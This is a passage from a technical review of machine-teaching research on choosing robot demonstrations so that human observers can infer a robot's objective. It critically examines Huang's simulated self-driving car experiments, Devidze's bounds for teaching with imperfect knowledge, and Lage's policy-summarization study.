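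The classical theory cannot represent repeated examples, because it works with sets, which contain each example only once. *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments* (2012) allows duplicates when teaching concepts whose labels are partly random. Singla and colleagues keep greedy selection but count contradicting the same candidate again as a gain, though a smaller one than the first time, so their algorithm adds redundancy without a separate rule for it. They prove that it needs at most a logarithmic factor more examples than the best possible teacher needs to meet a stricter limit on the learner's errors.

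The figures for repeated trips assume that each miss is independent of the others. That is reasonable for a viewer who glances at a phone now and then. It is wrong if a fifth of viewers sit where they can't see route B, because they will miss every showing, and the chance of success will stay at 0.80 however often the robot repeats the trip. Adding X and Y would help those viewers if they can see these trips. It would not help people who never notice mud, because that affects how they interpret every trip.

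Repeating an example can even strengthen a misunderstanding. After mistaking route B for A once, a gradual observer assigns probability 0.27 to the true cost. If this observer then sees X and Y correctly, the probability recovers to 0.73, whereas an exact observer could never recover. But if the robot repeats route B and the observer makes the same mistake again, the probability drops to 0.12, and it keeps falling with each further showing. A teacher would therefore want to know whether people understood an example before repeating it.

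An alternative is to select examples that people seldom misjudge. Telle and colleagues tested this idea with GPT-5-nano, a small language model from OpenAI, as the learner. They asked it whether given numbers were divisible by 5, 7, 11, 13 or 17, repeating each question 20 times to measure how often it was wrong. They then taught it one of the five divisors by showing it a single number divisible by that divisor and none of the other four, and asked 100 times which divisor it was. When the number had a low error rate in the first test, the model answered wrongly less than 10 percent of the time, and often never. A teacher who ignored these error rates would sometimes have picked numbers that led to wrong answers more than half the time, and occasionally every time.

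The relationship was weaker when each lesson consisted of two numbers, one divisible by the divisor and one not, because the model also made mistakes in combining them. Telle and colleagues chose a small model and limited its reasoning because stronger models rarely fail at such divisions. The experiment shows that avoiding examples that are hard to judge can improve teaching, but it provides little evidence about which robot trajectories people find hard.

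### When the teacher misjudges the learner

All these remedies depend on facts about the observer that a teacher can only estimate, such as the threshold τ or how often people look away. In *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020) examine how much harm a wrong estimate does.

Their learner sorts items into two classes and starts with some belief in each possible rule. When an example contradicts a rule, the learner multiplies its belief in that rule by 1 − η, where η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. With η = 1, one contradiction eliminates a rule, as it does for the exact observer. The teacher plans the whole lesson in advance and stops adding examples once it estimates that the learner's expected error is below a target ε.

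In this model, a teacher who assumes an exact observer stops far too early. Suppose a viewer of the mud example only halves their belief in a cost when a trip contradicts it (η = 0.5). The teacher shows route B once and stops, but the viewer's belief in the truth is then only 0.5. It would take six showings to raise it above 0.95.

The harm depends on what the teacher gets wrong. If the teacher misjudges the learner's initial beliefs, the damage is limited. Devidze and colleagues prove that when the teacher's estimate of each belief is at most a fraction δ₁ too low or δ₂ too high, the learner's error is at most

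ε × (1 + δ₂) ÷ (1 − δ₁)

With estimates that are up to 20 percent off in either direction, this is one and a half times the target.

No such limit exists for the learning rate. Their proof uses only two rules, the correct one and one that is wrong about every item. Showing k examples multiplies the odds in favor of the wrong rule by (1 − η)ᵏ, but a teacher who overestimates η thinks the odds have fallen further, and this gap grows with each example. If the learner starts with a strong enough belief in the wrong rule, the lesson has to be long, and the gap can become so large that the learner ends up wrong about half the time, however small the target error was.

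If the true rate is 0.5, the teacher assumes 0.6, and the target error is 1 percent, the construction requires 21 examples, after which the learner's error is about 52 percent. But the learner has to begin with odds of more than two million to one in favor of the wrong rule, and few passengers would be that certain about a car they have never seen. The theorem therefore shows that no general guarantee is possible, but it is weaker evidence of how badly a typical lesson would go.

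Underestimating the learning rate harms the learner less than overestimating it, but it wastes time because the teacher continues long after the learner has understood. Devidze and colleagues tested both errors in simulations with 160 images of moths and butterflies and 67 possible rules for telling them apart. The true learning rate was 0.5, and the teacher's estimate was off by up to 0.4. Overestimates could leave the simulated learner with a high error, and underestimates could make the lesson very long. Errors of up to 80 percent in the teacher's estimate of the learner's initial beliefs did much less harm.

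Huang ran a similar check for robot objectives with simulated observers of a self-driving car. A single example was enough for an exact observer to identify the true objective among 1,000 sampled candidates, because every other candidate led to an at least slightly different trajectory in that environment. Huang also generated longer sequences for tolerant and gradual observers, and tested all the sequences on observers whose τ or λ was off by a factor of two. Observers learned almost nothing from any sequence if they were more cautious than the teacher assumed. If they were less cautious, they did well with most of the longer sequences but still failed to learn from the single example. A teacher who is unsure how cautious people are should therefore assume more caution than seems likely, even though this makes the lesson longer.

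In the moth and butterfly simulations, deciding when to stop teaching caused most of the trouble. A wrong learning rate also distorts the teacher's judgment of which examples are useful, but this mattered less. Devidze and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the learner's actual progress during the lesson and continuing until it is good enough. For a robot, this could mean asking the viewer after every few trips to predict the next one. If a viewer who has seen route B still expects the robot to drive through all the mud, the teacher could notice this without knowing the viewer's exact tolerance.

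## The driving experiment: one example compared with several

Huang and colleagues used a simulated self-driving car to test which kind of observer people resemble, a question that the mathematics of approximate observers does not settle. They computed one teaching sequence for the exact observer and one for each of several approximate observers. They showed each sequence to a different group of people, then tested how well each group could recognize the car's driving. The exact observer's sequence was a single example, and the others were longer.

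### The simulated highway

The simulated road has three lanes and one other car. The self-driving car always starts in the middle lane at the same speed, and its goal is either to merge into the right lane or to drive forward. Everything else that varies concerns the other car. It can be in any of the three lanes, at one of 16 distances ahead or behind, and at one of 13 initial speeds. It then either holds its speed or changes to one of four final speeds over one of four lengths of time, which makes 17 patterns. Multiplying these options gives the number of environments:

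2 × 3 × 16 × 13 × 17 = 21,216

In two thirds of these environments (14,144), the self-driving car reaches its goal without having to react to the other car. The remaining 7,072 fall into three classes, and in each class the car can choose between two types of maneuver.

| Class | Where the other car starts | Environments | Maneuver types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | In the right lane, which the self-driving car has to enter | 3,536 | Speed up and merge ahead, or slow down and merge behind |
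| Braking | Ahead in the middle lane | 1,768 | Stay behind it, or change lanes and pass |
| Tailgating | Behind in the middle lane | 1,768 | Change lanes, or speed up to keep a safe distance |

The environments without interaction add two more maneuver types, merging right and driving forward, for a total of eight.

The car's objective has five features, all with negative weights, so the car loses points for each of them.

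| Feature | True weight |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the other car | −64 |
| Acceleration, squared | −0.1 |
| Deviation from the initial speed, squared | −1 |
| Turning away from the initial heading | −0.1 |
| Distance from the goal | −0.5 |

A bell-shaped function centered on the other car measures closeness. It stretches along that car's direction of travel, so driving a few meters behind the other car is penalized more than driving the same distance to its side. The weight of −64 isn't directly comparable with the other weights because Huang and colleagues scaled the other four features to run from 0 to 1 but left this one unscaled. They describe the resulting car as not overly cautious about keeping its distance.

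The simulated observers initially consider all 1,000 sampled candidates equally likely. To speed up the search for examples, Huang precomputed the best trajectory for every candidate in every environment, about 21 million in total.

### Why one example was enough for the exact observer

The single example was enough because no wrong candidate led to exactly the same trajectory. This is much easier to achieve on a highway than in the mud example, where every penalty between 2 and 4 points makes the same route best. A car can adjust its speed and steering by tiny amounts, so even a small change in the weights usually changes the best trajectory slightly.

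A made-up case with one choice shows the effect. A car is driving at 50 km/h and would like to be driving at 70. It loses (v − 50)² points for departing from its initial speed and c × (70 − v)² points for falling short of 70, where v is the speed it picks. Its best speed is

v = (50 + 70c) ÷ (1 + c)

If c is 1, the car drives at 60 km/h. If c is 3, it drives at 65, and a passenger might notice the difference. If c is 1.02, it drives at 60.1, and no passenger would notice. But an exact observer who sees the car drive at 60 rules out every value except 1, even 1.02. A trajectory consists of many such choices, so it can also determine the ratios between five weights.

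The algorithm only counts eliminated candidates, so it does not check whether a person could see the differences in the environment it selects. A different single example might therefore have taught people more, and if the group that saw this one learned little, that would not show that one example is always too few.

### Five models of an approximate observer

Huang and colleagues built their approximate observers from two ingredients. One is the updating rule, which is either tolerant or gradual. The other is the distance between the shown trajectory and a candidate's best one, for which they tried three measures:

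- Reward distance is the gap in score from the previous section.
- Euclidean distance is the physical distance between the two trajectories.
- Maneuver-type distance is zero if both trajectories belong to the same maneuver type and infinite otherwise. It describes people who notice that the car merged behind but not how closely.

To compute the Euclidean distance for a candidate θ, let pₜ be the car's position on the road at moment t in the shown trajectory, and pₜ(θ) its position at the same moment in the best trajectory under θ. The distance is the average over all n moments:

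distance(θ) = (‖p₁(θ) − p₁‖ + … + ‖pₙ(θ) − pₙ‖) ÷ n

The formula compares positions moment by moment, so two cars that follow the same path at different speeds count as far apart. Huang justifies the measure with psychological research in which straight-line distance roughly matched people's judgments of similarity between stimuli such as the locations of objects.

The three measures can give different results for the same candidate. Suppose the car merges behind the other car, and a tolerant observer considers three wrong candidates. The table uses invented numbers, with a tolerance of 1 point for the reward distance and 5 meters for the Euclidean distance.

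| Best trajectory under the candidate | Reward distance | Euclidean distance | Maneuver-type distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge behind, slightly farther back | 3 points: discard | 1 meter: keep | Same type: keep |
| Merge behind, much farther back | 3 points: discard | 10 meters: discard | Same type: keep |
| Merge ahead, by a narrow margin | 0.1 points: keep | 30 meters: discard | Different type: discard |

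The last row matters most for teaching. Under that candidate, merging behind earns only slightly fewer points than merging ahead, so an observer who compares points learns almost nothing from seeing the car merge behind. But an observer who compares how the trajectories look learns a lot, because the candidate predicts that the car will merge ahead.

Combining two updating rules with three distances gives five distinct models rather than six, because the rules coincide for maneuver types. An infinite distance exceeds any tolerance and also reduces a gradual observer's belief to zero. Apart from normalization, the gradual model with reward distance is the same as maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method machines use to learn from imperfect demonstrators.

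### How the parameters were chosen

Each model has a parameter that sets how tolerant or how gradual the observer is. Huang and colleagues chose its value using assumptions about how people learn, rather than estimating it from people's behavior. They reasoned that people can learn from examples, so the tolerance can't be too large, but that people are not exact, so it can't be too small, and that they should benefit from several examples. They tried eleven values for each parameter, the powers of ten from 0.00001 to 100,000. They kept the value that yielded the largest number of different examples, provided that the whole sequence raised belief in the truth by at least 0.1 over the first example alone.

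With the parameter fixed, the algorithm greedily adds the environment that most raises the simulated observer's belief in the true weights. It stops when no environment raises that belief further or when the sequence has ten examples. The longest sequence had eight.

This procedure builds the assumption that people need several examples into the approximate models, so any comparison with the exact model also compares several examples with one. The search also tries only powers of ten, so the closest value it tries could differ from the right one by a factor of about three. In Huang's simulations, a factor of two was enough to ruin the lesson for observers who were more cautious than assumed. An approximate model could therefore have failed with people because its parameter was badly set, even if its basic idea was right.

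### Results with simulated observers

Before recruiting participants, Huang and colleagues tested every sequence on every kind of simulated observer and measured the observer's final belief in the true weights. Each approximate observer learned best from its own sequence, as expected, because the algorithm had selected those examples to raise that observer's belief. The sequences for Euclidean distance also worked fairly well for the other observers.

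The exact observer learned the objective from every sequence, even from one made of random environments, which taught the approximate observers very little. Huang and colleagues, who had no human data at that point, expected people's success to depend on which examples they saw, so they concluded that the exact rule probably doesn't describe people. But the simulation does show that exact sufficiency gives a teacher hardly any guidance in this domain, because a random sequence meets that standard as well as a carefully designed one.

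### The test with people

Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and divided them among six groups, one for the exact model and one for each approximate model. At the end, they asked participants what the car's two possible goals had been and excluded the 30 who answered incorrectly, leaving 161, or about 27 per group. Each participant saw only one sequence, because examples of the same objective would have interfered with each other.

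Participants watched the examples one at a time, in the order the algorithm had selected them. They then faced six new environments, two from each class in which the cars interact. Each of the six maneuver types in those classes was the right answer once. For each environment, participants saw four trajectories, two of each maneuver type in that class, and picked the one that best matched the car's driving style. Huang and colleagues chose three wrong trajectories that scored clearly worse under the true weights, so that they would not look too similar to the right one. This is a fair test of whether people learned more than the general type of maneuver, since someone who knows the type still has to choose between two versions of it.

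Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how confident they were that each trajectory matched the car's style. The confidence score for a test is the rating of the chosen trajectory, counted as positive if the choice was right and negative if it was wrong. The scale therefore runs from −7 to 7, but zero is not the result of guessing. Someone who guesses among four trajectories with a steady confidence of 5 will average

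0.25 × 5 − 0.75 × 5 = −2.5

Someone who always recognizes the maneuver type and guesses between its two versions would average 0. Huang plots the groups' averages on an axis that ends at 1.5. At the same confidence, an average of 1.5 would mean getting about 65 percent of the tests right, so even the most successful group was far from predicting the car reliably.

The score rewards people for knowing when they don't know, which is sensible for passengers, because an overconfident passenger may be in more danger than an unsure one. But it combines accuracy with confidence. If two people each get two of six tests right, one with a confidence of 2 on every test and the other with 6, they score about −0.7 and −2. A group could therefore beat another without recognizing the car's driving any more often, just by being less sure of its mistakes. Huang and colleagues compare groups only on this combined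 score, so their results can't separate accuracy from confidence.

### Which approximate model taught best

Among the approximate models, Euclidean distance led to the highest scores and reward distance to the lowest. These differences fell short of the usual .05 threshold for significance (F(2,163) = 2.69, p = .07) in an analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance would explain. The updating rule had no detectable effect, though gradual models scored very slightly lower than tolerant ones, mostly when combined with Euclidean distance.

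Huang and colleagues suggest three reasons for this order. People may keep a wrong candidate in mind because its best trajectory looks like the one they saw, rather than because the one they saw would also score well under it. They may also notice differences within a maneuver type, such as whether a car merges just behind another or leaves plenty of room. And remembering which candidates are still possible may be easier than tracking a probability for each. All three explanations are plausible, but the order could be due to chance, since p was .07 for the distances and the updating rule had no effect.

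The second number in F(2,163) should be smaller than the number of participants in the analysis, but it is larger than the 161 people in the whole study, who include the exact-model group that did not belong in this comparison. One possible cause is that the design has six cells but only five different approximate models, so an analysis that entered the maneuver-type group in both rows would count those people twice. The discrepancy hardly matters if the value of F is right, because F = 2.69 also gives a p of about .07 with 130 people. But if double counting also affected F, the true p could be higher or lower.

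Huang's thesis chapter, which draws on the 2017 conference paper and the 2019 journal article, repeats the human results unchanged, including this statistic. It corrects the number of approximate models in the simulations from six to five, which reduces the simulated observers from seven to six and the sequences from eight to seven. Huang and colleagues are also more cautious about the models in the journal article's abstract, where they write that the models may not fully capture how people extrapolate from examples.

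### Comparing the best model with the exact one

The best-scoring model combined tolerant updating with Euclidean distance. People who saw its examples scored higher than those who saw the exact model's single example (Welch's t-test, p = .025). Huang and colleagues take this as support for their central hypothesis that teaching works better when it allows for imperfect inference. They caution that "not just any approximation will work," since most of the other approximate models did about as well as the exact one, although their sequences of examples were longer.

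The p-value of .025 makes the result look much stronger than it is, because Huang and colleagues picked out the best-scoring group after seeing the scores. The best of five groups has a good chance of beating the exact group by luck, even if all six lessons teach equally well. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons that could have been made, which gives 5 × .025 = .125. Since the hypothesis predicted the direction of the difference, one could argue for half of that, about .06. Bonferroni is also a little too strict here, because all five comparisons share the same exact group and so are not independent. The corrected result is only suggestive.

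The other four comparisons also don't prove that those models are no better than the exact one. With 27 people per group, a t-test detects a difference of half a standard deviation less than half the time. The winning model's p = .025 implies an observed difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Only large observed differences can reach significance in an experiment this small, so those that do are likely to be exaggerated.

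The experiment also tested each model with only one sequence of examples, for one car with one set of weights, and more participants would not have fixed this. A different sample of candidates, or a more cautious car, would have led the algorithm to choose other examples, and a different model might have taught people best. The experiment therefore compares six particular sequences and gives only indirect evidence of how well the methods behind them would work elsewhere. An earlier workshop abstract by Huang, Held and colleagues, *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, is consistent with the main study, reporting that models of noisy inference "can be beneficial" for teaching people. But it comes from the same group working on the same problem, so it is not an independent replication.

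Even if the winning sequence really is better, that would not show that people are tolerant Euclidean observers. Huang later checked how well each of the five approximate models predicted people's confidence ratings for the test trajectories. All five correlated weakly with the ratings, between .34 and .40. If one model described people much better than the others, its correlation should have been clearly higher. The simulations give some support to another possible explanation, that the Euclidean sequences did well because they teach many kinds of observers reasonably well. Such a sequence would be a safe choice for a group of people who reason in different ways, or in a way that none of the five models describes.

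### Did the number of examples matter?

The approximate models showed more examples than the exact one, so Huang and colleagues checked whether the number alone could explain the scores. They found practically no correlation between the number of examples a group saw and its average score on each test (r = .03), and concluded that the number of examples matters less than their quality.

Groups that saw more examples didn't generally do better across the models used to select them. This counts against a simple version of the case for redundancy, in which people's main problem is that they occasionally miss or misread an example. Adding examples alone therefore can't be relied on to improve on a minimal set.

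But the correlation can't show that additional examples are useless, because groups that saw a different number of examples also saw different examples, selected for a different kind of observer. If each additional example helped a little, but the models with the longest sequences happened to select the least helpful examples, the two effects could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero. The correlation is also imprecise, because it is based on only about three dozen averages, one for each group on each test. Even if these were all independent, a correlation of .03 would be compatible with a true value from about −.3 to .35. The real uncertainty is greater because all six averages from a group share the same number of examples.

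To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to vary them one at a time. One group could see only the first example of the winning sequence, a second group the whole sequence, and a third the example chosen by the exact model, followed by more of the same kind. The choice of model would explain the winning sequence's advantage if the first group did as well as the second, and the number of examples would explain it if the third group did.

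The exact model's group also had a disadvantage unrelated to how precisely people reason. The tests covered six types of maneuver, and a single trajectory can show only one. Someone who had only watched the car merge behind another car would have had to work out how it deals with a tailgater entirely from their idea of the car's trade-offs.

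## The follow-up experiments: showing both maneuvers

The first driving study compared several ways of choosing examples, but didn't show that choosing them is better than leaving them to chance. A passenger also sees the car drive, in whatever traffic comes up. Huang therefore ran a follow-up in which a new group watched the car in randomly drawn environments and then took the same kind of test as the earlier groups.

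### Eight random environments

Huang recruited 33 people for this group and kept the 28 who could name the car's two possible goals. They all watched the same eight environments. The longest sequence in the first study also had eight examples, and Huang chose this number to give the random group its best chance. In two thirds of the simulated environments the other car has no effect on what the self-driving car does, so a random sequence of eight contains on average only

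8 × 7,072 ÷ 21,216 = 2.7

environments in which the two cars interact.

A single random sequence might happen to be unusually good or bad, so Huang generated 1,000, ranked them by how strongly an exact observer would believe in the true weights after seeing each one, and used the middle one. This precaution probably achieved little, because in the simulations an exact observer identified the objective from a random sequence just as surely as from a carefully chosen one. If the middle sequence leaves that observer certain, so does every sequence ranked above it. About half of the 1,000 are then tied for first place, and the ranking can't separate a sequence with several revealing merges from one with hardly any. Ranking the sequences with one of the approximate observers would have worked better.

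The group that saw the examples chosen by the best approximate model, which combined tolerant updating with Euclidean distance, scored higher than the random group, but not significantly (Welch's t-test, p = .23). The group that saw the exact model's single example seemed to do worse than the random group, although Huang reports no test of that difference. An example from which a perfect reasoner could learn the whole objective may therefore teach people less than eight examples chosen at random, though the unequal number of examples makes the comparison lopsided. Huang also recruited the random group after the first study, so participants were not randomly assigned between it and the earlier groups, and any change in who was available on Mechanical Turk could have affected the scores.

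### One maneuver without its opposite

Huang then looked at each test's scores separately. People tended to do well when the right answer was a type of maneuver they had seen in an example. When they had seen only the opposite type, they did worse than people who had seen neither. Those who had watched the car merge behind another car, but never ahead of one, tended to think it would always merge behind.

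The scoring probably exaggerates this effect, because it penalizes confident mistakes. Someone who has seen neither maneuver and guesses among the four trajectories with a confidence of 3 averages −1.5. Someone who is sure of the wrong maneuver and picks it with a confidence of 6 scores −6, but would have scored −3 with a confidence of 3. So of the 4.5-point difference between them, only 1.5 points come from worse choices and 3 come from greater confidence, though both matter to a passenger.

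To measure the pattern, Huang defined the number of helpful examples for each maneuver type. If A is the maneuver type that a test asks about and B is the opposite type in the same class, then

helpful(A) = number of examples of A, if there are any

helpful(A) = −(number of examples of B), if there are none of A

Suppose a sequence has five examples. The car merges behind another car in three, stays behind a slower car in one, and passes a slower car in one. The table gives the count for each of the six tests.

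| Right answer in the test | Examples of this type | Examples of the opposite type | Helpful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge behind | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Merge ahead | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Stay behind | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change lanes for a tailgater | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed up for a tailgater | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The counts add up to 2. A fourth example of merging behind would raise the first count to 4 and lower the second to −4, so the total would stay at 2. One example of merging ahead would raise the second count from −3 to 1 and the total to 6. This could explain why the number of examples a group saw was practically uncorrelated with its scores in the first study. If the count's assumption about how people generalize is right, another example of a familiar maneuver helps on one test and hurts on another, unless people have also seen the opposite maneuver.

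The correlation between the helpful count and the average confidence score was r = .83, so the count accounts for about 69 percent of the variation among the averages. Huang's reported p-value (1.4 × 10⁻¹¹) is consistent with 42 averages, which would be six tests for each of seven groups, including the random one.

This correlation probably overstates how well the count would predict new scores. Huang devised the count after noticing the pattern in the same scores, so a strong correlation was to be expected. The 42 averages also come from only seven sequences of examples. And there was just one test for each maneuver type, so a difficult test could produce part of the correlation. For example, if the merge-ahead test were hard and few sequences included that maneuver, low counts would go with low scores even if the examples didn't influence anyone's answer.

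### Adding coverage to the selection rule

The next step was to change the algorithm so that it would show every maneuver type. Instead of maximizing only the simulated observer's belief in the true weights θ*, it now maximizes

P(θ* | examples) + ν × (number of different maneuver types among the examples)

ν is 0 while another example can still raise the belief noticeably, and 1 after that. The algorithm therefore begins with the same examples as before. Once more examples stop helping the simulated observer, each new maneuver type adds a full point, which is more than any remaining gain in belief, so the algorithm adds the types it has not yet shown. For each one, it picks the environment that is best for the observer's belief. It continues until the sequence covers all eight types, including the two in which the other car has no effect. In their earlier workshop abstract, Huang and colleagues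 had proposed an algorithm that combines a model of noisy inference with coverage.

Huang recruited 63 people for the second study and kept 53, split into two groups. One group saw the best approximate model's sequence, extended to cover all eight types. The other saw eight random environments, one of each type. The earlier groups served as the two conditions without coverage. The table shows how each condition compared with the random baseline.

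| How the examples were chosen | Without coverage | With coverage |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Baseline | p = .159 |
| Best approximate model | p = .23 | p = .049 |

The group with both coverage and the approximate model scored highest and was the only one to beat the baseline significantly. Huang concludes that coverage and the right model of inference each help, but that a teacher needs both to do better than random examples.

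The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks in the table. If the groups were similar in size and in the spread of their scores, the p-values imply that the three groups scored about 2.0, 1.4 and 1.2 standard errors above the baseline. The two groups with coverage therefore differed by only about 0.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than half the time. The two groups that saw the approximate model's examples differed by about 0.8 standard errors. So the study doesn't show that combining the model with coverage works better than using either alone. Huang also notes that the significant result wasn't corrected for multiple comparisons. A Bonferroni correction for the three comparisons with the baseline would raise its p-value from .049 to about .15.

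The analysis of variance, which pools all four groups, contains an error. Huang reports a marginal effect of coverage, F(1,107) = 1.82, p = .07, but that F gives a p of about .18. A t of 1.82 would give .07, so Huang may have printed t in place of F, which would then have been about 3.3. The distances from the baseline don't show which figure is wrong, because they imply a t of about 1.6, between 1.82 and the 1.35 that corresponds to the printed F. Either way, the effect is not significant at the usual level.

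The conditions also differed in more than coverage. Both random groups saw eight examples, but the group with coverage saw six environments in which the cars interact, while a random sequence contains fewer than three on average. The group with coverage might have done better just because it saw more interactions. The approximate model's sequence became longer when the algorithm added the missing types, so that comparison can't separate the effect of coverage from the effect of more examples. A cleaner experiment would show everyone six interactions. One group would see each of the six maneuver types once, and the other would see three types twice, one type from each class.

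The choice of tests also favors coverage. Each of the six maneuver types was the right answer once, so anyone who always expected the same maneuver would get its opposite wrong. On a road where the car nearly always merges behind, someone who always expected it to do so would rarely be wrong, although those rare mistakes might be the dangerous ones.

Even so, all three groups scored above the baseline, and both groups with coverage scored above their counterparts without it. This is weak evidence for coverage, but adding a few examples takes little effort when the lesson is in a simulator.

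### Why one-sided examples might mislead people

One-sided examples can mislead people even if they reason well about the robot's objective. In the mud example, each step costs 1 point, and the viewer thinks a mud square costs an extra 1, 3 or 5 points. The correct value is 3. Suppose the viewer has to predict whether the robot would cross two mud squares to avoid an eight-step detour. It would if mud costs an extra 1 or 3 points, because crossing then adds 2 or 6 points, less than the detour's 8, but not if mud costs an extra 5, because crossing then adds 10. Before seeing any examples, the viewer gives the right answer a probability of two thirds.

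The viewer then watches the robot take a two-step detour around one mud square, which rules out a cost of 1. Only 3 and 5 remain, so the probability that the viewer correctly predicts the opposite maneuver falls to one half, even though the viewer has reasoned perfectly and is closer to the true cost of mud. An example in which the robot goes straight through the mud would correct this by ruling out 5.

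The same thing could happen on the highway to people who notice which maneuver the car makes but not exactly how it drives. Seeing it merge behind rules out the most aggressive objectives but leaves all the overly cautious ones, so people would then expect too much caution. On this account, coverage helps because the other maneuver rules out the most cautious objectives. However, the first study included a model of an observer who notices only maneuver types, and the examples chosen using that model did not teach people best. This is some evidence against this being the whole explanation, although the differences between the models were not significant.

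People may also treat a missing maneuver as evidence, though none of these studies tested this explanation. A viewer who believes that someone chose the examples to teach may reason that the teacher would have shown the car merging ahead if it ever did so, but would conclude much less if the maneuver were missing from a random recording. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026), a 2016 paper reposted ten years later, found that demonstrators adapt to their audience. In a grid with three possible goals, participants who had to show a partner the reward's location chose a route that set the goal apart from the others in an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for participants who just collected the reward. But these experiments examined only demonstrators, and Ho and colleagues left for future research the question of whether observers learn more when they know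 that someone is teaching them. For the driving lessons, an experimenter could show everyone the same one-sided sequence and tell only half of them that the examples were drawn at random. If this explanation is right, that half should be less surprised when the car merges ahead.

### Remembering similar situations

Huang takes the importance of coverage as a sign that people don't rely only on inferring the objective. They might first decide which type of maneuver to expect, which requires having seen each type, and only then consider the details. Or they might infer an objective that applies only to one kind of situation. Huang modeled a third possibility, that people rely on similar situations they remember. Psychologists call this exemplar-based reasoning and have found that it describes how people sort things into categories.

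In the exemplar model, the predicted probability of a trajectory ξ in a new environment E depends on all n examples the person has seen:

P(ξ | examples) ∝ g(E, E₁) × h(ξ, ξ₁) + … + g(E, Eₙ) × h(ξ, ξₙ)

Here g measures how similar the new environment is to the one in an example, and h measures how similar the two trajectories are. Huang sets g to 1 if both environments belong to the same class, such as merging, and to 0 otherwise. If the trajectories belong to different maneuver types, h is 0. A person who has never seen the car merge ahead therefore assigns that maneuver zero probability.

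For trajectories of the same type, Huang sets h to the Euclidean distance between them. This must be a mistake in either the formula or the calculation, because distance measures how different two trajectories are. Under this formula, a trajectory 10 meters away from the remembered one would be ten times as likely as one 1 meter away, and an exact copy would be impossible. In the text, Huang describes the opposite, that people find a trajectory more likely if it resembles one they have seen. If Huang also used the distance in the calculation, the correlations reported for this model do not test that idea.

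Huang also combined the two kinds of reasoning in a hybrid model. For each trajectory, the hybrid takes the smaller of the inference model's and the exemplar model's probabilities and rescales the results. People who reason like this expect a maneuver only if it fits both the objective they have inferred for the car and what they have seen it do.

Suppose a viewer has twice seen the car merge behind another car. In a new merging situation, inference from the viewer's idea of the objective gives merging ahead a probability of 0.6 and merging behind 0.4, treating each maneuver as a single trajectory. The exemplar model predicts 0 and 1. The smaller values are 0 for merging ahead and 0.4 for merging behind, so after rescaling the viewer is certain that the car will merge behind, even though inference favored merging ahead. If the viewer had instead seen one example of each maneuver, both equally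 similar to the new situation, the exemplar model would predict 0.5 for each. The smaller values would be 0.5 and 0.4, and merging ahead would have a probability of 0.56 after rescaling. In this model, a single example of a maneuver can be enough for the viewer to expect it, if inference already favored it.

The hybrid also implausibly makes no prediction about a class if the viewer has seen no examples from it, however much they have learned about the car's trade-offs elsewhere. The exemplar model gives every trajectory in that class a value of 0, so the smaller value is always 0. Making no prediction in this case fits the finding that people do better after seeing neither maneuver than after seeing only the wrong one. But it also means that what people learn from merging can't help them predict how the car deals with a tailgater, and such transfer is the main reason for teaching an objective.

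Huang compared each model's predictions with people's confidence ratings for the test trajectories, averaged within each group.

| Model | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Inference about the objective (five versions) | .34 to .40 |
| Exemplars | .40 |
| Hybrid (with each version of inference) | .40 to .61 |

The best hybrid accounts for about 37 percent of the variation in the average ratings, compared with 16 percent for exemplars alone, while the weakest hybrid is no better than exemplars alone. Huang takes this as a sign that people used both kinds of reasoning. But the hybrid was fitted to ratings from the same studies that had suggested the idea, and taking the smaller value is one of many ways to combine two models. Testing a lesson designed for a hybrid observer would have been a stronger test, but Huang's studies didn't include one. The model also assumes that people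 divide traffic into the same classes and maneuver types as Huang, who defined them by hand.

### Imitation and inference outside driving

In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) provide independent evidence that people sometimes predict from similarity. They asked whether people who watch a program act infer its objective or imitate it, expecting the same action in similar situations without thinking about goals. They designed one set of examples for each kind of learner.

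The examples for inference came from SCOT, the set-cover algorithm that looks for the smallest sufficient set. Lage and colleagues modified it to produce a set of fixed size, so it stopped early if that size was too small for a sufficient set and added random trajectories if it was larger than necessary. The examples for imitation came from an algorithm that repeatedly adds the situation that most improves a similarity-based learner's predictions in other situations.

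The 147 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, each saw one set of examples for one of two tasks. In the first, a program chose among four treatments for simulated HIV patients, whose condition appeared as a bar chart of six blood measurements. The experiment disguised the names of the disease and the drugs. In the second, a program moved across a grid of colored squares, where each color had its own reward. After three practice questions, participants predicted the program's action in nine new situations and then described how they had decided.

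| | HIV treatment | Colored grid |
|---|---|---|
| Described imitation | 78% | 15% |
| Described inference | One participant | 27% |
| Accuracy with examples chosen for imitation | 45% | 38% |
| Accuracy with examples chosen for inference | 33% | 37% |
| Accuracy of random guessing | 25% | 20% |

In the HIV task, nearly everyone who described a clear method compared bar charts, and the examples chosen for imitation led to significantly better predictions. This is understandable, because inferring an objective is of little use to someone who can't work out what each treatment will do to the patient. Lage and colleagues suspect that people rely more on imitation when they don't know a domain well. They had designed the experiment to make such a difference visible, by picking examples and test situations for which simulated learners did much better with the set chosen for their own method.

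In the grid, more people described using inference than imitation, although most descriptions were too vague to classify. People did about equally well with the set-cover examples and the examples chosen for imitation, even though the set-cover examples should have had a large advantage. A program that inferred the rewards got all nine tests right after seeing the set-cover examples, but only 22 percent after seeing the others. People learned far less than the program from the set-cover examples and more than it did from the others.

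In the grid task, the 20 people who described inference got 66 percent of the tests right, while the 11 who described imitation got 27 percent. Inference may have worked better there, but attentive participants may also have been more likely both to predict well and to explain themselves clearly. Even those who described inference did no better with the set-cover examples than with the others. With about ten people per set, a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected, but one as large as the program's should have been visible.

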